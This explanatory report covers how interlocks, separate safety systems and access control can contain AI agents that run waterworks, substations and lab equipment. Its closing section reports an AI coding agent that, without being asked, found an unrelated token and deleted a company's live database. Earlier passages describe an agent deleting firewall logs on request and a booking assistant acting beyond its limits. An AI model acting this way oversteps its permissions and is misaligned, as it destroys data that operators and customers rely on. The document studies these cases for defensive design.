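The EU has spread the relevant duties over several laws with different starting dates.

| Rule | Who has to act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy duty in the AI Act | Providers and deployers | Authorities enforce it from 2 August 2026 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
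| Machinery Regulation | Machine manufacturers | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk rules for Annex III of the AI Act | Providers and deployers | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | Machine manufacturers | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act dates follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They reflect the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

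The delay temporarily puts training before design, reversing the engineers' order. Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains, but providers have almost another year before Article 9 obliges them to design for mistakes. Systems already in use by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to install a poorly protected assistant before Article 9 applies and avoid significant design changes afterward.

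Annex III, point 2, of the EU AI Act covers AI intended as a "safety component" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission published draft guidelines on how it interprets this point in May 2026. They aren't binding, but Jones Day expects them to become a benchmark for the authorities (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act*, 2026). According to McCann FitzGerald, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and AI that only supports, informs or optimises does not count. The user must also be a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate directive.

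The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are not always easy to reconcile. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network counts as high-risk, but tools that forecast electricity demand or warn a grid control centre of coming outages do not. Software that detects anomalies in grid data counts as high-risk where it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, but not where a human operator checks the anomalies and the tool only adds information to the decision. This distinction fits poorly with the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which state that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so does not affect its classification.

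The chlorine assistant would probably be a borderline case. Its purpose is to carry out orders, so the provider could deny that it is a safety component, even though a bad order sent through it could harm people. An AI that checked setpoints for danger would count much more clearly. If only the checker counted, the heavier duties would fall on the safeguard and not on the system that makes it necessary. But the Commission counts AI that adjusts traffic lights as a safety component, and a regulator could treat automatic dosing the same way. Providers can't avoid this classification by splitting the work among several linked agents, because the draft requires them to be assessed together. If the government has not designated the waterworks as a critical entity, which seems likely for a small one, neither the assistant nor the checker is high-risk under this heading.

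The Machinery Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers equipment such as dosing pumps and is clearer about the order. Its Annex III requires manufacturers to design risks out, then protect against the rest, then inform users. The regulation aims to protect people, including in cases of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The omnibus moved the rules for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into this regulation, but the Commission must still write the details. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the rules' effectiveness will depend on those details. The British government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy.

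The new Product Liability Directive (2024) may have a wider effect, because it does not depend on the high-risk label and explicitly covers software. An injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not negligence. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's recitals extend this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and give the example of a machine user who loses concentration. They also state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

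If a resident fell ill from the overdosed water and the assistant was defective, the operator's typing error would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the resident, because the directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's act. If the operator herself was hurt, she would have a weaker claim, because a court may take the injured person's own fault into account. The waterworks could not claim for a ruined pump under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

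### American law and the operator's duties

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The Restatement treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Its commentary requires a safer design, where one is reasonably available, rather than a warning that leaves a significant risk. This is close to ISO's order.

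A manufacturer can still be liable when someone misuses its product in a foreseeable way. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a driver who had been drinking took a sporty new car past 100 miles an hour on tyres that were unsafe at that speed. A federal appeals court held Ford and Goodyear liable for inadequate warnings because it was foreseeable that someone would drive such a car that fast. Many states relax the duty to warn professionals about dangers they should already know, but a supplier that advertises its assistant to people with no technical background would find that defence harder to use. Courts also disagree on whether software is a product.

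Both legal systems put some duties on the organisation that runs the equipment. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk AI must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If following the instructions may create a risk, they must suspend use and report the risk. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A waterworks that names its part-time operator as overseer but gives her no time to look at the logs would arguably be in breach.

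American infrastructure rules place even more of the responsibility on the operator. Federal drinking-water law makes the waterworks, not its software supplier, responsible for meeting the chlorine limit and employing qualified staff. Mandatory reliability standards for the power grid likewise bind the companies that own and run it. For AI specifically, *Mitigating AI Risk*, published by the Department of Homeland Security in 2024, advises infrastructure owners and operators to account for their own circumstances, but this guidance creates no legal duty.

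An employer can also take over responsibility by undoing the designer's work. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker caught his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in the manufacturer's safety gate to suit its production. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a defective design, even if it could have foreseen the hole.

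## What physical guards and interlocks teach

The safety gate in the Reed-Prentice case was an interlocked guard, meaning the moulding machine could not run while the gate was open. Railways and substations use interlocks across whole stretches of infrastructure. Only some of what makes these devices reliable carries over easily to software.

### How the devices work

The simplest device is a fixed guard, such as a sheet of metal or mesh bolted over moving parts. The *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, points out that a fixed guard doesn't depend on moving parts of its own. But fixed guards suit only places that nobody needs to reach during normal work.

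Where people regularly reach into a machine, designers use an interlocked guard. A switch on the door frame keeps an electrical circuit closed while the door is shut, and the motor cannot run unless that circuit is closed. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocking devices, requires such a guard to prevent the dangerous motion until the door is closed and to trigger a stop if someone opens it while the machine is moving.

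If opening the door of a heavy centrifuge only cut the motor, the drum might spin for another minute. Guard locking keeps the door bolted until the operator has pressed stop and a sensor detects that the drum is at rest. The centrifuge can restart once the door is closed and locked again, but it does not do so automatically.

A trapped key can link a power switch to a door without any wiring between them. The machine runs only while the key is in the switch. To get in, a worker turns the machine off, which releases the key, and uses the key to unlock the door. The door lock then holds the key until someone closes the door. With only one key, the power cannot be on while the door is open, but an uncontrolled spare would make that possible. Some systems also release a second key, which the worker keeps while inside so that nobody can start the machine. Similar locks can hold valves and electrical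 switches in position, so the method also suits waterworks and substations.

With a two-hand control, a press closes only while the operator holds down two buttons placed well away from it, so neither hand can be in the press. OSHA warns that an operator can defeat some of these controls by holding a button down with an arm, and that two-hand controls don't protect a colleague who reaches in. A hold-to-run control moves the machine only while someone keeps a button or pedal pressed, so the machine stops if the operator trips or walks away. This is impractical for running a waterworks all day, but it works well for short, risky jobs such as moving a sluice gate during repairs.

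Lockout protects the people who do those repairs. OSHA's *LOTO Tutorial* has the worker find out what energy the machine uses, shut it down, isolate it at a switch or valve, and padlock that switch or valve. The worker then releases any stored energy, such as pressure in a pipe, and checks that the machine is de-energized. When several people work on the same machine, Keene State College has each attach a personal lock with its own key. Only the person who applied a lock may remove it, according to the Teamsters' *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout–LOTO)*, a union summary of the American rule. A tag reading "Do Not Start" is weaker because it only warns people.

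OSHA's rule *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* does not count push buttons and other control-circuit devices as isolating a machine from its energy source. An AI assistant works entirely through control circuits. If a mechanic asks it to keep pump 2 off, a colleague can still ask it to start the pump an hour later. If the mechanic padlocks the pump's disconnect switch in the off position, the colleague's request cannot start the pump.

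### Permissives, trips and failing safe

Engineers use "permissive" for an interlock that prevents a machine from starting and "trip" for one that forces it to stop. ISO's interlocked guard does both. At the small waterworks, a permissive might keep the dosing pump from starting unless water is flowing past it. A trip might stop the pump when a sensor reads more than 4 mg/L of chlorine.

When the part-time operator orders 15 mg/L by mistake, the pump is already running and the water is flowing, so the permissive does nothing. The trip acts only once the overdosed water reaches the sensor. If the pipe from the pump to the sensor holds 5,000 litres and the plant treats 50,000 litres an hour, the water takes six minutes to get there, and by then all 5,000 litres contain too much chlorine. A limit that rejects the setpoint prevents this overdose but doesn't help if the pump sticks at full speed,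 so the plant needs both the limit and the trip.

A good interlock also fails safe, meaning that its own breakdown stops the machine. Designers usually achieve this by letting the machine run only while current flows through a safety circuit. Pye explains in the trade magazine *Drives and Controls* that a safety switch works by opening this circuit. A cut wire, a blown fuse or a power failure also interrupts the current, so the machine stops just as it would if someone opened the guard door. If the machine needed current to stop, a cut wire could go unnoticed until someone reached inside. Some switches also have rigid parts that force stuck contacts open without relying on a spring.

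A drawback of failing safe is that a loose connector will sometimes stop a healthy machine. Failing safe also requires a safe state to fall back on. Stopping a press protects everyone nearby, but a water plant that stops its chlorine pump for long sends undisinfected water to the town.

### Railway signals and points

On early railways, a signalman could set the points, the movable rails that switch a train between tracks, in a position that conflicted with the driver's signal. In 1856 the English engineer John Saxby patented a way to work points and signals together. Within a few years, railways were installing frames in which the levers physically locked one another.

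Suppose a railway junction has one lever for the points, one for the main-line signal and one for the branch signal. Each lever has two positions, so there are eight combinations. The main-line signal may show clear only when the points lie towards the main line, and the branch signal only when they lie towards the branch. Both signals may show stop at any time. Four combinations are therefore safe, and the interlocking frame makes the other four mechanically impossible.

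In a common design, each lever moves a notched steel blade, and small sliding blocks sit between the blades. When the signalman clears the main-line signal, that lever's blade pushes a block into a notch in the points lever's blade, which locks the points. To send the next train down the branch, he has to return the main-line signal to stop, move the points, and then clear the branch signal. If he pulls the branch signal lever first, he feels that it won't move. The frame protects passengers from the mistakes of both badly trained and tired signalmen.

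A purely mechanical lever frame cannot detect trains, however. At Quintinshill in Scotland in 1915, a signalman forgot about a local train standing close to his signal box and cleared the signals for a troop train. More than 200 people died. The railway had provided collars that would have blocked the signal lever, but the signalmen had to put them on by hand and had not done so.

Track circuits removed much of this reliance on memory. A weak current in the rails holds up a relay, an electrically operated switch, which allows the signal to show proceed. When a train's wheels short-circuit the rails, the relay drops and the signal shows stop. A broken wire or a dead battery has the same effect.

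Even this design fails safe only against the faults its engineers expected. Near Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a loose wire left from rewiring fed current to a relay that should have had none, so the signal failed to protect a stationary train. Another train ran into the stationary one, and 35 people died. Anthony Hidden's public inquiry found that the technician responsible had taken one day off in the previous 13 weeks, and that nobody had done the independent wire count that should have revealed his mistake.

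### Switching errors at substations

A substation contains circuit breakers and disconnectors, and confusing them can be fatal. A breaker can interrupt a heavy current because it extinguishes the electric arc that forms when its contacts separate. A disconnector provides a visible gap in a circuit that a breaker has already interrupted. If someone opens a disconnector while it is carrying a heavy current, the arc can persist, destroy the equipment and burn anyone nearby. Nearly identical devices for the neighbouring line are often only a few metres away, so a hurried technician can choose the wrong one.

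Chinese utilities call the interlocks against such errors the "five preventions". These interlocks aim to stop people from operating the wrong breaker, opening or closing a disconnector under load, earthing a live circuit, energising an earthed circuit, and entering a live compartment. Earthing connects a dead circuit to the ground to keep it harmless while people work on it.

Suppose a crew has to take line 101 out of service for repairs. A typical set of rules works like this:

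| Step | Condition for the step | Error the condition prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Open breaker 101 | None | None; the crew has to choose the right breaker |
| Open the disconnector on the line side | Breaker 101 is open | Opening a disconnector under load |
| Open the disconnector on the busbar side | Breaker 101 and the line-side disconnector are open | Opening a disconnector under load, or in the wrong order |
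| Close the earthing switch | Both disconnectors are open and a detector shows no voltage | Earthing a live circuit |
| Open the compartment door | The earthing switch is closed | Entering a live compartment |

The busbar is the shared conductor that feeds all the lines. The crew opens the line-side disconnector first in case the breaker has failed to open. A fault on the line side is beyond the line's own breaker, which may still clear it, but a fault on the busbar side could cut off every line. To restore power, the crew reverses the order, and the disconnectors stay locked until the earthing switch is open.

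If a technician walks to line 102 by mistake and tries its disconnector, the lock holds because breaker 102 is still closed. But nothing stops him from opening breaker 102 and cutting power to its customers, because an interlock can test whether a disconnector is carrying current but not which line he meant to work on. State Grid, China's largest grid company, allowed for this in its 2006 rules, which accepted a prompt as protection against operating the wrong breaker but required physical enforcement of the other four preventions.

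Many Chinese substations use software to enforce the order in which equipment is operated. The operator rehearses the sequence on a computer, which checks each step against the rules and loads the approved sequence into a portable electronic key. The key then opens coded locks on the real equipment, one at a time. In some versions, an operator could unlock a device, forget to operate it and go on to the next, so later designs also check that the device has moved. An AI agent could draft the sequence, and the same checks and locks would guard against its mistakes.

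### Keeping the safety system separate

A trip is of little use if the fault that causes the danger also disables it. Suppose the waterworks' only chlorine sensor gets dirty and reads zero. The controller keeps adding chlorine to correct the apparent shortage, and a trip connected to the same sensor never acts.

Chemical plants and refineries use a safety instrumented system, a separate control system whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is passed. It typically has its own sensor, logic and valve or power switch. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, treats keeping them independent of the ordinary controls as the normal arrangement. Because the two are separate, engineers can update the ordinary controls, or add an AI assistant to them, without changing the safety system.

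A part shared by a controller and its safety trip can make accidents much more frequent, as a rough calculation shows. If the chlorine controller fails dangerously once in ten years and a fully separate trip fails to act one time in 100, an overdose gets through about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that one controller failure in ten comes from a shared sensor and disables the trip as well. Engineers call this kind of shared fault a common cause. These shared failures alone let through 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 overdoses a year, and the remaining failures add 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0009. The total is about one overdose in 92 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before.

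The Buncefield fuel depot in England had a separate safeguard against overfilling, but it failed in December 2005. The gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling, and the control room's high-level alarms depended on that gauge. An independent switch should have shut off the flow, but it did not work because the site had never fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed, the vapour exploded, and 43 people were injured. A safeguard that nobody uses from day to day can stay broken for months, so operators have to test it regularly.

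### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) used lawsuits and government records to reconstruct six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. Producing X-rays took about 100 times as much beam current, and a turntable had to place a metal target and a filter in the beam's path. If the beam came on at that strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received far too much radiation. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL, the manufacturer, decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied largely on software checks.

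In March 1986, an experienced operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error it missed changes made during most of that time. The screen showed the correct treatment, but the machine's settings no longer matched each other.

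When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The dose monitor showed 6 units out of the 202 she had requested, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the sensors. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the beam fired again. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the 180 her patient should have received. He died five months later. The same error killed another patient at the clinic after a treatment in April.

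It would be unfair to call the operator careless. The manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most messages had nothing to do with patient safety, and the machine allowed up to five restarts with a single key, so operators learned to dismiss the messages, including the one that mattered. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

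The Therac-20 is a good comparison because it had the same programming error as the Therac-25. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that its fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever new students used the machine, then hardly at all for months. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unexpected ways. When this triggered the error, the protective circuits kept the beam off, and the result was only a blown fuse or tripped breaker.

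Fixing that error would not have made the Therac-25 safe, because a different one caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A counter with a maximum value of 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and on that pass the software skipped its check of the turntable. AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, a separate turntable interlock, and a foot switch that the operator had to hold down to move parts of the machine.

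Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on software alone. They also criticise AECL for following up reports poorly and for a risk analysis that left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. More broadly, they argue that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. Designers seem to have learned this only in part, since the hardware backups that remain are often controlled by software, as Leveson observes in a 2017 retrospective, *The Therac-25*.

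### An AI agent behind interlocks

Good interlocks are independent of the system they protect, simple enough to check, and on the only path to the hazard. They also fail safe, make it visible when they block an action, and are hard to defeat. A recent laboratory experiment helps show which of these properties software can have.

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), Penkov, Fu and colleagues let an AI agent operate a magnetron sputtering system, a vacuum machine that coats glass with layers a few nanometres thick. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude models, wrote the machine's recipes and submitted them through 17 tools. The control software checked every command and applied its interlocks before anything reached the hardware. After two corrections based on measurements, the agent produced a mirror whose layer spacing was within 1% of the target.

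Software interlocks can sit on the only path to the equipment, and this is the best feature of the design. The agent's commands pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' panels, so an action blocked at a panel is also blocked for the agent. At the waterworks, a chlorine limit built into the operator's screen would not apply to the assistant's orders, because the assistant doesn't use the screen. A limit in the controller applies to orders from both the operator and the assistant.

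The control software also rejected three uploads because it was in local mode, which reserves control for people at the machine. The block held even though the agent, which had instructions to stop in that situation, kept checking whether remote mode had returned.

A software interlock can be independent of the control software if it runs on separate hardware with its own sensors. A separate controller runs the sputtering machine's vacuum system, and the workstation can read its state but cannot command it. The interlocks on the agent's path are less independent because they run inside the same control application that carries out the recipes. An error in that application could cause a dangerous command and also disable the interlock meant to block it, much as happened on the Therac-25.

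An interlock should be simple enough to check thoroughly. An engineer can examine all eight positions of a three-lever frame, and a rule that rejects any chlorine setpoint above 3 mg/L is almost as easy to test. Software that checks a whole recipe is harder to get right. The sputtering system's validator treated some characters in comments as commands. It also didn't check parameter names, so a wrong name caused an error only once the recipe was running. A language model is far too complex to check in this way, which is a good reason to keep it out of the interlock.

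Moderately complex software can handle interlocking on modern railways. British Rail's Solid State Interlocking, which entered service at Leamington Spa in 1985, uses three processors that compare results, and the system can outvote or shut down a faulty one. But all three run the same program, so voting doesn't protect against an error in that program.

A well-designed press fails safe, so a cut wire stops it automatically, but a frozen program can leave its last command in force. Designers can add a watchdog, a simple circuit that stops the machine if regular pulses from the program stop arriving. This catches a crash but not a program that keeps running with wrong data. When a fault paused the recipe on a sputtering machine, no valve closed and the gas kept flowing, because nobody had defined a safe state for the machine to hold during a pause.

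A signalman can feel when a lever is locked, but the agent's tools reported success as soon as the control software accepted a request, and if an interlock then refused the action, the refusal appeared only in the event log. In one case, the software accepted a badly formed command, discarded it and logged nothing, so the caller believed that a power supply was on when it was off. Penkov and colleagues recommend reading the equipment's state after every command. A waterworks assistant should do the same before it tells an operator that it has stopped a pump.

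The status shown on an operator's display has to come from the equipment itself. On Wales's Cambrian line in 2017, signalling computers lost their temporary speed limits when they restarted, but the signallers' display still showed the limits as loaded. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that a train had approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h.

To bypass a steel guard, someone has to go to the machine with a tool, whereas anyone with the right permission can change a software limit from a desk, perhaps at many sites at once. ISO's 2024 standard devotes a chapter to reducing people's reasons for bypassing interlocks. Those reasons matter at least as much when the interlock can be changed in a settings menu. According to Penkov and colleagues, nobody can bypass their interlocks through the agent's connection, but they did not test this against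 deliberate attempts. They contrast their work with that of a laboratory that ran 1,932 attack scripts against the safety filter on its own quantum computing equipment and found that one stage of the filter could be evaded.

The paper describes no run in which an interlock had to stop a dangerous command from the agent. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can do useful work behind interlocks, but provides little evidence of how well they would contain a serious mistake. Another reason for caution is that the lead author owns the company that sells the control software, although the paper lists 16 defects, several of them in that software.

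Several ordinary errors got past the checks. An operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine completed a run on an empty holder because it had no sensor for the glass. The agent's first recipe passed validation without a warning but made the layer spacing 20% too large, because the agent had received calibration figures that were wrong for the machine's current condition. Measuring the finished mirrors revealed the spacing error.

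Before the chamber runs, the lead author also found that the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the configuration file. The emulator, a software copy of the machine that operators use for practice, read the same file, so recipes that worked there would have opened the wrong valve on the real machine. An interlock that relied on those labels would have checked the wrong valve too. At a waterworks, someone has to go to the pipe, open each valve in turn and confirm that the valve that moves is the one named on the screen.

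## Access control for people and for AI agents

Interlocks and limits apply equally to every command, whoever sends it. But somebody has to be able to change the limits, add a pump or correct a swapped valve label, and a billing clerk should not be able to. Access control governs who can make these changes. It begins with authentication, which establishes who is making a request, for example by asking for a password and a code from a phone. Authorisation then determines whether that person may do what they ask.

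### Four roles at a waterworks

Most systems attach permissions to roles and assign people to those roles, because a separate list for every employee soon goes out of date. At the small waterworks, the clerk might be a viewer and the woman who covers several sites an operator. An engineer maintains the controllers, and a safety engineer is responsible for the trip that stops the dosing pump at 4 mg/L. In this table, the "band" is the range of chlorine setpoints the controller accepts, which is 0.5 to 3 mg/L.

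| Role | Read levels and alarms | Change a setpoint within the band | Change the band | Change the safety logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety engineer | Yes | No | No | Yes, with a second person's approval |

The table follows least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Permissions therefore don't have to rise with seniority. The safety engineer cannot change the chlorine setpoint, because her job doesn't require it.

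The table also separates duties so that no one person can remove every protection. If an engineer means to extend the band to 3.5 mg/L but types 35, the trip still acts at 4 mg/L because he cannot change it. If he could change both settings, one mistaken belief about the proper chlorine level could lead him to set both wrongly.

A small waterworks may not employ four such people, but a contractor or a neighbouring utility's engineer can fill the upper roles. If the operator has to hold two roles, a separate sign-in for each will keep her from changing the band by accident during routine work, but nobody else will check the band she chooses.

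### Rights that depend on circumstances

Roles rarely change, but the state of the plant can change by the hour. Attribute-based access control adds facts about the person, the equipment and the moment to the decision. The waterworks might accept a new chlorine setpoint only if all of these conditions hold:

- The sender is an operator who has passed a test on chlorine dosing with the current software.
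- She is on shift.
- She is at the plant, or the change is no larger than 0.2 mg/L.
- Nobody is repairing the dosing pump.
- The new value lies within the band.

The location condition would have stopped the operator's order for 15 mg/L, which she sent on her way to another site. The sputtering machine's "local mode", which reserved control for people beside it, is a stricter version. Banning all remote changes would be simpler still, but someone who covers four districts would probably respond by asking a colleague on site to use his login.

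The system has to check these conditions at every command. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns about AI systems that check permissions only at start-up. The agencies worry about an attacker exploiting an outdated approval, but an honest operator can also act on one. If she signs in at eight and a mechanic opens the pump at ten, her old permission would still let her start it.

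More conditions also mean more wrongful refusals. If two operators swap shifts without updating the roster, the one on duty can't change anything, which is one reason a plant needs an authorised way to get access in an emergency.

### The confused deputy

None of this works unless the system can identify who made each request. Suppose the waterworks gives its assistant a single login with an engineer's permissions so that it can help everybody. The SCADA system then checks the assistant's permissions and has no record of who typed the request. The clerk can change the band by asking the assistant, even though her own screen doesn't let her. Before the waterworks introduced the assistant, she would have needed both an engineer's login and the knowledge to make the change.

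Programmers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's paper. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers who used its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file, the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the customer's, so the compiler overwrote the billing records with its notes.

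Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm, and the explanation is the same either way. The compiler had authority from both its owner and its user, and could not indicate which authority it was using for a given file.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give a modern example. An organisation lets an AI agent install software updates and, for convenience, allows it to write anywhere on the company's computers. Someone outside the IT group asks for a security update and adds "please clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which record network traffic, because its permissions allow it to. The agencies cast the sender as a malicious insider, but a helpful employee who thought the logs were clutter could make the same request.

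### The lower of two sets of rights

A simple remedy is to accept a command only if both the person and the agent have permission to give it.

Suppose the assistant is allowed to read everything and set the chlorine between 1 and 2 mg/L. The clerk can use it only to read levels. The operator can use it to choose a setpoint from 1 to 2, although the plant's screen lets her choose from 0.5 to 3. An engineer who wants to change the assistant's 1 to 2 range has to do it at his workstation. Giving people narrower rights through the assistant than at the screen makes sense because the assistant may misinterpret what they type.

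Some tasks don't fit the rule because the program needs access that its users shouldn't have. Tymshare's compiler had to write to a statistics file that was off limits to its users, and a waterworks assistant has to add entries to a log that operators must not edit. Hardy's team first tried a command that let a program choose whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. He preferred "capabilities", references that both identify a thing and grant permission to use it. The assistant would hold one capability for adding to the log. To change the chlorine, it would need another, which the operator would pass along with her request and the clerk doesn't have.

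Strict limits also make an assistant less useful to beginners. A clerk who answers a call about brown water might reasonably want someone to flush the main. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and cloud services, separates the right to propose a change from the right to carry it out. A clerk with the right to propose could have the assistant draft the flushing order and send it to the operator. The survey found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for those that change configurations. That is a good reason to let a new assistant read and propose for some time before it executes anything.

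### Identities and credentials for agents

To apply the rule, the system has to identify both the agent and the person directing it. If the agent signs in as the operator, the log will attribute every change to the operator, including the agent's mistakes. If the whole shift shares a login, the system can't determine which person's rights to compare with the agent's.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project on giving agents identities that systems can tell apart from human ones. The project would also link each agent to the user who delegated the work and record the agent's actions under its own name.

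The agent needs a credential, such as a password or a digital token, to prove its identity or its permission. A permanent credential with wide permissions is convenient but dangerous. The plant can instead issue one for each task. When the operator asks for 1.7 mg/L, the plant's login server could give the assistant a token that allows one change to one setpoint, between 1 and 2 mg/L, within the next ten minutes. With two such requests a day, a usable token exists for at most 20 minutes a day. The operator never has to give the assistant her own password. Industry coalitions also asked NIST to make this possible, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

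Limiting a token to the permissions a task needs is easy only when someone knows in advance what the task requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable", and leave the question open. It is probably easier to answer at a waterworks, where an agent chooses from a short list of commands, than in cloud computing, where an agent may write a new program to solve its problem. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST is still collecting comments, so designers don't yet have the practical guide the project is meant to produce.

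The equipment must also enforce the permissions, however a command reaches it. In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes beyond the permitted booking period and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). If the assistant was using an ordinary member's account, the booking system presumably hid these actions from members' screens but did not block them.

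### The April 2026 guidance on zero trust

Many plants have trusted anything already on their own network. Under "zero trust", a plant instead checks identity, context and risk repeatedly, because an intruder may already be inside. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government departments and agencies, applies the idea to OT. The guidance is about attackers and does not discuss AI, but several of its measures would restrain a careless operator's AI assistant equally well.

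CISA's most useful recommendation here is to set read and write permissions for individual data points inside a controller. The waterworks could let its assistant read every value but write only the chlorine setpoint. The assistant could not change the trip level or the alarm settings, so an operator who typed "clear that alarm" could no longer cause it to disable the alarm permanently. CISA also recommends separating control systems from safety systems and requiring a second proof of identity for changes to the logic of critical equipment. In OT, that second proof is often physical access, so the engineer has to be in the plant.

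The guidance suggests "just-in-time" access for powerful permissions, which means a person receives them only when needed and for a limited period. Plants already use it to limit equipment vendors to agreed maintenance windows. CISA adds that such access must be granted promptly, or staff will set up unofficial workarounds.

The agencies acknowledge that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, and that operators at some sites share privileged accounts. An old PLC may execute any properly formed command it receives. The usual substitute for authentication on the PLC itself is a "jump host", a well-protected computer that checks the identity of every remote user before letting them through. The jump host protects the PLC only if the assistant has no other route to it.

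CISA advises against connecting the office login system directly to the one for OT, since an intruder could move from one to the other. This makes the rule about the lower of two rights harder to apply, because an assistant on the office network identifies the operator by her office login, which the plant is not supposed to accept. The operator could sign in separately on the plant's side before the assistant changes anything. This takes her longer, but it stops the clerk from making changes through the assistant.

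WaterISAC's *CISA Guidance* (2026) passed the document on to water utilities the next day. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on agents, which CISA also helped write, appeared that same week and goes further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A waterworks that followed this advice would not let an assistant change the chlorine setpoint at all.

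### The PocketOS database

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database to an AI agent on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

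To delete the storage volume, the agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The volume held the live data, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds. When customers arrived at rental counters the next morning, the firms had no record of their bookings.

Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the database, and the company got all its data back, according to Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

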